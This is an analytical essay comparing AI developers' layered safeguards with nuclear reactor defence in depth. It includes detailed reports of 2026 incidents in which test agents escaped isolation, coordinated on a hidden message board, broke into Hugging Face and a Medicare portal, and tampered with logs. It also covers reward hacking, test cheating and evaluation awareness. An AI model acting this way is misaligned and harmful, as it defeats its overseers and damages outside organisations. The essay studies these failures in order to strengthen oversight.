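Filters that read one answer at a time are less suited to agents, whose harm may lie in a long series of ordinary-looking commands. OpenAI therefore monitors agents in stages, which Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes:

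1. Activation probes look for warning patterns in the numerical activity inside the network.
2. Reviewer models examine the agent's reasoning and its use of tools.
3. Investigative agents can read the entire record to understand a sequence of actions and decide whether a person needs to intervene.
4. Human responders investigate and act.

According to Help Net Security, the first stage covers every token the model produces. The automated investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models.

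A model is easier to catch cheating if its written reasoning includes its plan to cheat. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how well a model's written reasoning shows what it is doing, and measures it during training and before deployment.

These measures closely match the instruments and inspections at a reactor's Level 2 in detecting problems, but they are less good at correcting them. A reactor's control systems return the plant to normal operation, while the responses that AI developers describe mostly block an answer or stop the work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change as they gain experience, lists one measure closer to correction, in which the agent is made to discard its plan and form a new one from a clean start.

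### Level 3: automatic blocking, isolation and limited permissions

Blocking is the simplest automatic response. When a classifier's score passes a set limit, the system refuses the request or cuts off the answer. The classifier serves two levels, because recognising harmful content is detection and cutting off the answer is control. The reactor protection system is similarly hard to assign to one level.

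Stopping an agent can take longer. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August 2026, the monitoring system should send an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This matches good nuclear safety culture, in which doubt should lead to a stop, but the agent may have about an hour to act first.

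The September guidelines go further and recommend an alert system that can pause a run automatically before it leads to harm, much as a reactor's safety systems start without operator action. They also recommend monitoring with high recall, which catches nearly every real case but produces more false alarms.

OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool the company introduced on 9 November 2026 to track and stop AI workloads. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, the tool can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop order. A person or a monitoring system has to give that order. Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on researchers building an off switch into each experiment. Reactor designers separate safety systems from the equipment they protect for much the same reason.

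Isolation limits what an agent can reach in the meantime. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside three layers of isolation. A sandbox restricts what the model may do. A virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) separates the work from the physical computer. Network and cloud boundaries cut the whole cluster of computers off from the internet.

OpenAI looks for gaps in its isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they should be separated from. The guidelines also recommend attacking every service that a model could access during training, such as a store of saved web pages. Isolation is in place before anything goes wrong, so it resembles a reactor's containment more than an emergency pump. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI warned against relying on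 sandboxing alone.

Limited permissions matter most when full isolation is impossible, as with an agent that answers email or edits a company's code. The agent gets only the access its task requires, so a mistake or a hidden aim can do less damage. OpenAI has reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that persist between tasks, and removed shared services that an attacker might exploit.

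Permissions can also change during an incident. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes systems that lower an agent's authority, pause its calls to outside services or hand the decision to a person. If an agent keeps a memory between tasks, blocking a single action may not be enough, because a malicious instruction from a web page may stay in the memory and the agent may already have copied it into later notes. The system can freeze a suspect memory or stop the agent from retrieving it.

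The survey recommends recording which stored item set off the action, what the agent derived from that item and whether the item stays frozen until someone reviews it. Engineers can learn more from this record than from a count of blocked actions. However, the record does not repair the later notes, and the survey finds the same gap in the tools it discusses.

### Level 4: incident response and withdrawal

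At Level 4, people take over from automatic responses that have failed. Anthropic's planned response to jailbreaks does this on a small scale. Staff learn of a new jailbreak from the slower monitoring or from a bug bounty. They retrain the classifiers, test them against the new technique and realistic cases, and deploy the improved version. If they cannot do that immediately, they can change the model's instructions to reinforce its limits. Cases that need judgment go to human reviewers. These steps repair the safeguard but cannot retract answers that users have already received.

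Responders also need to know what has happened, which the operators at Three Mile Island did not. For AI, they can learn this from records. OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping transcripts of agents' work in storage that nobody can overwrite. This prevents agents from altering the transcripts to hide what they did, and engineers from altering them by accident. Anthropic's broader aim, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or models, and training that departs from its Constitution.

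The strongest response is to withdraw the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can stop offering the model, restrict it to trusted users or return to an earlier version. It can also stop training, as OpenAI did for 11 days with its most capable models after a model got past network restrictions in September 2026. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra belongs to Level 1 instead, because it happened before release.

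Withdrawing a model prevents further use, except through published or stolen weights, but it does not undo changes an agent has already made on other computers.

Companies paid less attention to this stage a few years ago. In 2023 Ee and colleagues examined the voluntary commitments leading developers had made that July and found significant room for improvement in incident response and monitoring after release. Anthropic and OpenAI have since described both in much more detail, but mainly for models they run themselves.

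### Level 5: protecting people outside the company

After a reactor accident, the authorities know where the radioactive material is coming from, who is responsible for protecting the public and which plan to follow. Harm from an AI system may occur anywhere a user or an agent can reach, and the developer may not know who the victims are. If an agent breaks into a company's computers, the developer's logs may be the best record of what it did, in which case the company needs a prompt and full account from the developer.

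Governments need warning too. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit this law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic's 2024 plan included a rapid process for sharing information about threats with partners. A report protects people only if someone acts on it, as the authorities do after a warning at a reactor's Level 5.

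The other kind of Level 5 measure makes society harder to harm. For AI that could help create new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack, recommend ways to detect and respond to one early, and share this work with policymakers. Ee and colleagues wanted the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to assess, at least every one or two years, how frontier AI affects the country's ten most vulnerable critical functions. Practical steps could include fixing software flaws faster and watching more closely for new diseases.

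Most of this work has to happen before an attack, unlike an evacuation. It still belongs at Level 5 because it protects people when all of the developer's safeguards have failed. It also helps against published or stolen models, which the developer cannot monitor.

The largest gap is in emergency planning. The IAEA's advisers insist on off-site plans no matter how strong the earlier levels are, but none of the company schemes requires public authorities to have rehearsed an emergency plan before a model is released.

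### Layers around something that acts

An AI agent can look for ways around its safeguards, whereas the uranium and fission products inside a reactor's barriers only respond to physical conditions such as heat and pressure. If a restriction keeps the agent from finishing its task, it may try one command after another until something works.

A model's weights are more like a material, since a developer can lock them away. Anthropic plans to require more than one person to authorise access, grant access only temporarily, and let researchers work without handling the weights directly. It also plans to use decoy weights to reveal intruders. These measures can protect the weights from theft, but a model in use has to send its output to the outside world, so it also needs other layers.

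Some of those layers lie inside the model. Alignment training changes the model's weights, and a refusal comes from the same network that holds the dangerous knowledge. A reactor's ceramic fuel pellets are a partial parallel, because the fuel is itself a barrier. But engineers can test the ceramic separately, which nobody can do with a model's alignment. Alignment may also get worse from one version to the next, as it did in GPT-6.1 Astra, even if the layers outside the model stay the same.

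A stolen copy of the model includes the inner layer of safeguards, the model's refusals, although the thief can try to remove them with further training. The outer layers (classifiers, monitors and network restrictions) stay with the developer.

Unlike a reactor, an AI system also tends to have its loosest enclosure when it is in full use. A reactor needs all its barriers at full power, and workers open the vessel only after shutdown. OpenAI, for example, isolates a model most strictly during training, when the company is least sure of the model's alignment. Employees may later give the model access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code, and OpenAI then depends more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

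### How closely the measures match

In the table, "close" means an AI measure does the same job as its reactor counterpart at the same point in the sequence. "Partial" means it does only some of the job, or only in some conditions. "Absent" means the developers' schemes include no real counterpart. The grades describe what a measure is for, so even a close match may be unreliable.

| Level | AI measure | Match | Reason |
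|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data filtering | Partial | It removes some dangerous knowledge, but a model may infer the rest or look it up |
| 1 | Alignment training | Partial | It aims to prevent deviations, but nobody can measure directly how well it has worked |
| 1 | Testing before release | Close | Like commissioning tests, it can keep a faulty system out of service |
| 1 | Margin before a dangerous limit | Absent | Evaluators cannot yet say with confidence how large it should be |
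| 2 | Classifiers and monitoring | Close | They look for early signs of trouble, as plant instruments do |
| 2 | Return to normal operation | Partial | Most responses stop the work instead of correcting it |
| 3 | Automatic blocking and pausing | Partial | Some responses are automatic, but others wait for a person |
| 3 | Isolation | Partial | It encloses a model in training, but useful work requires openings |
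| 3 | Limited permissions | Partial | They reduce the damage an agent can do, but do not stop it |
| 4 | Incident response | Partial | It can repair safeguards, but cannot recall harmful answers |
| 4 | Withdrawal of a hosted model | Close | The developer can limit further harm by ending access |
| 4 | Withdrawal of published or stolen weights | Absent | Other people control the copies |
| 5 | Warning victims and governments | Partial | Some reporting channels exist, but the developer may not know whom to warn |
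| 5 | Hardening society against misuse | Partial | It protects people after other layers fail, but most of the work must come first |
| 5 | Rehearsed public emergency plan | Absent | The companies' schemes do not make release depend on one |

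## How did the layers perform in the 2026 incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in tested all five levels in practice, and both companies have published dated accounts of it.

The fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers events from April to the end of July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' behaviour up to 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them are from METR and one is from Redwood Research, both independent organisations.

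OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. The benchmark includes 198 tasks that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests, and some of these may be impossible. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. From 8 July some of them, mostly agents with impossible tasks, began to communicate through an improvised message board. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the board, with over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

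| Level | In place | Did it act? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alignment training and task instructions | It did not prevent the behaviour | First signs about two months before the attack |
| 2 | Security monitoring | It raised early alerts, but missed the attack itself | Eight days from the first theft of data to the next alert |
| 3 | Isolation; classifiers switched off | Isolation gave way twice; nothing stopped the runs automatically | 47 hours from repair to the next escape |
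| 4 | Security responders | They stopped the runs on 19 July | Five and a half hours from the alert |
| 5 | Contact with the victim | OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July | Seven days after the attack ended |

### Level 1: prevention

Each agent had instructions to use only one specified flaw in the target software. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task and joined it anyway.

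OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training, which had not only failed to prevent it but had also rewarded it. Some training tasks rewarded the model after it copied a hidden answer or used parts of its environment that it should have left alone. OpenAI's later reviews found that both habits became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

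The accounts differ on why the agents attacked. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's investigators, who describe an attempt to steal the test solutions. OpenAI gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already generate the answers. They think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make a cheated answer look legitimate. The agents expected the scorer to check their methods, but the investigators understand that OpenAI had not built such a check. If they are right, better protection for the answers would not have removed the reason for the attack.

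Removing impossible tasks might have done more. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### Level 2: detection

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

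The agents' activity then overloaded a shared internal service, which went down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the failure found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important the message board was.

At Three Mile Island, a misleading light hid the open valve from the operators. OpenAI's responders had better information on 27 June. They correctly identified the run and the message board but misjudged how serious the situation was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and did not act on others.

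The monitoring did not alert the researchers running the tests during the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work, and less on research runs. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI improved the system with knowledge of this attack, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the system would catch a different one.

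### Level 3: isolation and automatic blocking

The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could use the shared service to obtain software. They first reached outside computers through it on 26 May. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents were on the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents found others. On 9 July the network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect, but the agent got out by another route.

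OpenAI had deliberately left out automatic blocking. It switched off the classifiers that normally stop dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The agents also ran without the instructions and the reviewer model that OpenAI uses in its products. Isolation was therefore the main obstacle between the agents and the outside world, and no automatic system halted a run when isolation failed.

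OpenAI later tested the effect of the missing measures in experiments it calls preliminary. It found that its usual product instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These results suggest that the test conditions made an attack much more likely, but they do not show that the product safeguards would have stopped 700 cooperating agents.

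### Level 4: stopping the agents

OpenAI did not end the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. The team later recovered records of about 17,600 actions, the first of them from 9 July. Its tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time.

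OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned new activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, and the company did not at first connect it to Hugging Face. Agents then extended their control of the research systems and created another administrator account before responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

Complete withdrawal took longer. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July. Six days later it found one more version and shut that down too. All these copies were on OpenAI's own computers, where withdrawal should be easiest. To withdraw a model quickly, a developer needs a complete list of where it is running.

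### Level 5: the victim spoke first

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know which model the agents used. It had already closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

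The companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked for them to be cancelled. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its agents' likely role that day and informed the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

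Other developers' safeguards also slowed Hugging Face's investigation, which was Level 5 work. Its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attackers' commands, but the models' misuse filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own servers.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed customer content in five datasets, and it found no tampering with its public models. But the agents had much wider access, running code on 41 of its production workers and downloading four private code repositories. Their narrow focus on the benchmark probably limited the harm more than any layer at OpenAI did.

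### The Medicare portal

Another incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government documents released on 23 November, OpenAI agents gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June UTC (19 June in eastern Australia). OpenAI had logged the access by 12 August. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, and officials saw the message the next day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

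The government therefore heard of the access 12 weeks after it happened. For about eight of those weeks OpenAI apparently did not know, and for at least four it knew but had not told the government. At an Australian inquiry in October, OpenAI conceded it should have given notice sooner. It had notified over 100 organisations by then. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reports that the breach might never have come to light without the company's disclosure.

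Level 5 performed worse here than in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and could protect itself before it knew who was responsible, while the Australian government depended on OpenAI's warning.

### What a nuclear operator must report

Nuclear operators work to much shorter deadlines. Under US rules, a plant has 15 minutes to assess and declare an emergency once its instruments show that one exists. After the declaration, it must notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour.

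The main agreement between countries is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It covers accidents whose radioactive release may cross a border and endanger people in another state. The country where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify any state that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It must also give the time, place and nature of the accident and keep supplying information. The convention sets no deadline in hours.

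Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected contamination from it two days later, and the Soviet government did not announce the accident until that evening. In July 2026, Hugging Face was in a similar position to Sweden's, except that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, whereas the Soviet authorities had known about their accident.

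A duty to notify can only shorten the delay between recognising an incident and reporting it. It would have made little difference to Hugging Face, because OpenAI informed the company on the day it made the connection. Hugging Face needed earlier detection. In the Medicare case, a 24-hour deadline could have saved about four weeks, although officials would still have needed a faster way to pass the warning on. Mandatory reporting was under discussion in Australia at the time of the October hearing.

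Even with such a duty, developers would have to decide which events count. A nuclear operator can compare instrument readings with emergency levels that it agreed with the authorities beforehand. In June, OpenAI had no equivalent scale for its agents' behaviour, but it is now developing one that links types of misbehaviour to a required response.

### What the incidents cannot show

These were tests or internal runs, as were the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, so they are weak evidence of how often the safeguards around a released product fail. Developers also rarely publish the cases in which a layer worked, and an analyst would need to count those as well as the failures to estimate a failure rate like the 1-in-1,000 rate that engineers cite for a reactor's Level 3.

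The outside evidence covers some levels better than others. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied mainly the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that they disclosed any important removals. Their remit did not include OpenAI's detection and response, so the times given here for its actions at Level 4 come from OpenAI itself. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, which makes Level 1 harder to judge.

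The records have weaknesses too. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long for a person to read, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had made in small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletion of records but could not rule it out.

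METR has since asked for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and the safeguards active at the time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

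## Does AI have anything like the known physics of a reactor?

After the July attack was over, OpenAI pieced together what its agents had done. Reactor designers, by contrast, calculate how the core would respond to a fault before anyone builds the plant, and they use the results to decide how fast the later levels of defence must act.

### Why operators can control a chain reaction

The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation of a chain reaction divided by the number in the generation before. At k = 1 the power is steady. Reactivity, written ρ, expresses how far the reactor is from that balance:

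ρ = (k − 1)/k

Most of the neutrons from a split nucleus appear at once. In a water-cooled reactor, these prompt neutrons take roughly 0.0001 seconds to cause the next split. If there were no others, the time in which power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) would be this generation time divided by the reactivity. For a small reactivity of 0.001:

0.0001 s ÷ 0.001 = 0.1 s

After one second the power would be about 22,000 times higher. Control rods take seconds to move, so neither a person nor a machine could use them to hold the reactor steady.

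Delayed neutrons solve this problem. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come from fission products that decay some seconds later. Physicists call this fraction β, and they use λ for the average rate at which those fission products decay, about 0.08 per second. As long as ρ stays well below β, the reaction cannot grow without waiting for the delayed neutrons. The time for power to grow by a factor of e is then approximately:

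(β − ρ)/(λρ) = (0.0065 − 0.001)/(0.08 × 0.001) ≈ 69 s

The power first jumps by about 18%, then climbs by roughly 1.5% a second, which leaves time to respond. Denker (2021), a self-described non-expert, gives similar timescales in the notes *Nuclear Reactions* and says a typical reactor would be unmanageable without delayed neutrons.

If ρ reaches β, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, and power can multiply many times within a second. Engineers call this prompt criticality. Because they know β, they know how large a sudden increase in reactivity would be too much, and they can limit how much any one control rod can add.

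Enrico Fermi relied on this physics in December 1942, when his team started the first reactor under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recounts the experiment. Before his team withdrew a control rod for the last time, Fermi announced that the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. At k = 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold before he shut the reactor down. The approximation above gives a doubling time of about 85 seconds for the same k, which is fairly close for such a simple formula.

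Most reactors also have negative temperature feedback. As the fuel heats up, its uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons, so fewer are left to split uranium-235. The water becomes less dense and slows neutrons less, and fast neutrons are less likely to split uranium-235. Both effects reduce reactivity when the power rises, without any action by instruments or staff. An unnamed American official told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the reaction in Western water-cooled reactors also dies down when steam forms in the core. He added that US plants could have a slight opposite effect at certain points in the life of their fuel.

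Engineers combine all this in computer models and validate them by comparing their predictions with measurements from experiments and working plants. Engineers learned more as the industry moved from small experimental reactors to progressively larger ones. The IAEA's 1996 report therefore bases the choice of postulated accidents on analysis supported by operating experience from nuclear plants and from industry in general.

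### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had much less favourable physics. It was an RBMK, a Soviet type with graphite to slow the neutrons and boiling water to cool the fuel. Because the graphite did most of the slowing, the water affected the chain reaction mainly by absorbing neutrons. When water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer, so the power rose and produced more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, after the steam bubbles, or voids, in the water.

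The design documents gave the coefficient as negative. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the IAEA's advisers, reports calculations made after the accident. With fresh fuel, a complete loss of cooling water would have lowered the reactivity by 2β. Once the reactor had reached steady operation, with staff regularly replacing spent fuel, the same loss would have raised it by 4β to 5β. A rise of one β is enough for prompt criticality. Other effects still kept the reactor stable against quick changes in normal operation, but they were too weak to do so on the night of the accident.

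The control rods had a separate defect. A length of graphite hung below most of them to keep water out of the space left by a rising rod. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water underneath. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, which raised the reactivity in the lower part of the core. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin by increasing the power there, and the rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

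Engineers had discovered this "positive scram" effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about it and said design changes would follow, but made none. Apparently many people in the industry thought the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

The operators had one figure that could have warned them, the operating reactivity margin, which expressed how much control-rod absorption remained in the core as an equivalent number of rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the rules required a shutdown if the margin fell below 15 rods, but the reactor's documentation did not mention that at low values the emergency protection could have the opposite of its intended effect. The crew thought the limit was meant to help them keep the power evenly spread. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50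 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a value. Later calculations cited in the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* put the margin at eight rods shortly before the final test.

In that test, a turbine was left to run down while it powered some of the cooling pumps. The crew planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat, could not get the reactor above about 200, and went ahead anyway. Almost all the rods were out, and the incoming water was close to boiling. As the turbine slowed, so did its pumps, and more steam formed. The emergency rods then started down, and a surge of power destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's advisers think the rods were probably decisive but accept that nobody may ever know for certain.

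In 1986 the advisers relied on a Soviet account that put almost all the blame on the operators. Six years later they gave more weight to the design and found that several of the supposed violations had not broken any rules. They still criticised the crew severely for changing the test on the spot.

Chernobyl weakens the claim that reactor operators can rely on known physics, but it also shows how useful a good physical model is. Some analysts who tried to reproduce the surge found that steam alone did not easily account for it, so they looked for another cause and identified the control rods. Soviet experts confirmed the rods' effect in 1987. The necessary physics was known before the accident, but the designers had published a wrong value for the void coefficient, and the warning from Ignalina had not changed how the crew ran the reactor.

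### What AI developers can predict

The best-established prediction in AI concerns training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls smoothly as developers use larger networks and more data. A common formula is:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the amount of training data. The other letters are constants that researchers find by training smaller models and fitting a curve to the results. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model became. A developer can use this curve to estimate the loss of a very expensive model before training it.

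This is useful for planning a budget, but a safety team can learn little from it. Loss is an average over a huge quantity of text, so learning to break into a server may barely improve a model's loss. No accepted formula converts loss into a list of specific abilities or predicts how a model will behave in situations unlike those in its training. The curve is also fitted to past results rather than derived from an understanding of what happens inside the network, so it gives no equivalent of β, a value at which the behaviour is known to change.

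Developers therefore have to build a model and then test it. These tests can replace prediction only if they measure ability reliably and the model behaves in them as it would in real use. Recent evidence casts doubt on both conditions.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon". It gives the model software tasks that take a skilled person different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June, METR (2026) applied this method to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

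Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. The result depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
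| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both. None of the three methods is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

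METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research work. That conclusion may well be correct, but it depends on the trend holding for the model that METR could not measure. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

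Instruments can mislead reactor operators too. At low power, Chernobyl's crew had to rely mainly on detectors outside the core, which could not show how power was distributed inside it. Engineers could explain that fault from the position of the detectors. METR suspects that the wording of its prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, but has no theory for calculating the effect.

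### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which presents a way to measure it, traces the first reports to Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic hid an odd sentence in a long text for the model to find, and the model suggested that somebody might have put it there as a test.

Such remarks have since become common. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims. Anthropic reported that the share for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures include only awareness that a model puts into words, so they could leave out cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it.

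Researchers can also study the question by asking models directly. *EvalDetectBench* describes an earlier benchmark in which nine frontier models had to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. A model that can tell the difference when asked does not necessarily act on it. But the highest score was for agents, whose behaviour in tests matters most because they can do harm directly.

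Evaluation awareness also makes good results harder to interpret. METR finds Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI noticed it and would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Having few incidents is a good sign at a nuclear plant, but an AI model with the same record could be either safe or good at hiding what it does.

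### The reactor comparison in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Yudkowsky and Soares use reactors in a much broader argument about superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all of humanity together. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if anyone builds it with methods like today's, it will end up with aims that nobody intended and kill everyone. According to Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book describes several "curses" that have ruined ambitious engineering projects, including reactors and space probes. Nuclear engineers at least know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs out of control, but nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI. Developers have only what the book calls "folk theories" about when a system will be dangerous.

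*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes Fermi's experiment, which had no containment, no inspectors and very little else that people now associate with nuclear safety. It concludes that Fermi's understanding prevented a disaster, and that inspectors and rulebooks would have been little use to people who did not know what the uranium and graphite bricks were doing. According to the paper, our understanding of AI is very far from that level.

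Reviewers disagree about how much the comparison adds. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, found that the history of such projects made aligning a superintelligence on the first attempt seem harder. Transformer's *Book Review* accepts many of the book's worries about AI but calls its five pages on reactors and Chernobyl "particularly misplaced". It says more of the growing evidence from actual AI systems would have been better.

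The comparison is right about the main difference, that AI has no known quantity that works like k, but it oversimplifies the reactor side. The effect of reaching prompt criticality depends on the feedback, although the supplement describes it as the point where a reactor explodes. Operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately go past it for a fraction of a second, and the heating of the fuel ends the pulse. At Chernobyl, the feedback increased the power instead. The crew there also did not know how close their reactor was to the threshold, so knowing the threshold was not enough.

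The book's strongest point is that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to defeat them, but the methods must then work on the first system that is strong enough. Reactor engineers had to learn from several serious accidents, and they could because people survived to study them. Today's AI incidents are also recoverable, so this argument applies far more to future systems than to Sol.

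### Working with incomplete knowledge

One reply is that researchers are beginning to look inside the models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion weights. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was being tested. The best probe for every model scored above 0.7 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. They also changed that internal activity, a technique called steering, to see whether the models' behaviour would change.

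The researchers could compare versions of one model family, Olmo, from every stage of training. Signs of evaluation awareness were already present after the first stage, grew while the models learned from example answers, and then stayed about the same. The effect of steering kept growing at each stage. A developer who wanted to reduce this awareness would therefore need to examine the earliest training as well as the last steps.

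This is a first step toward the kind of instrument a reactor has, but a probe that scores 0.7 makes many mistakes, the study covers only one property, and the models were probably much smaller than the most capable ones. A physicist can calculate a core's response from measured properties of its materials, but interpretability researchers cannot yet calculate what a network will do from its weights without running it.

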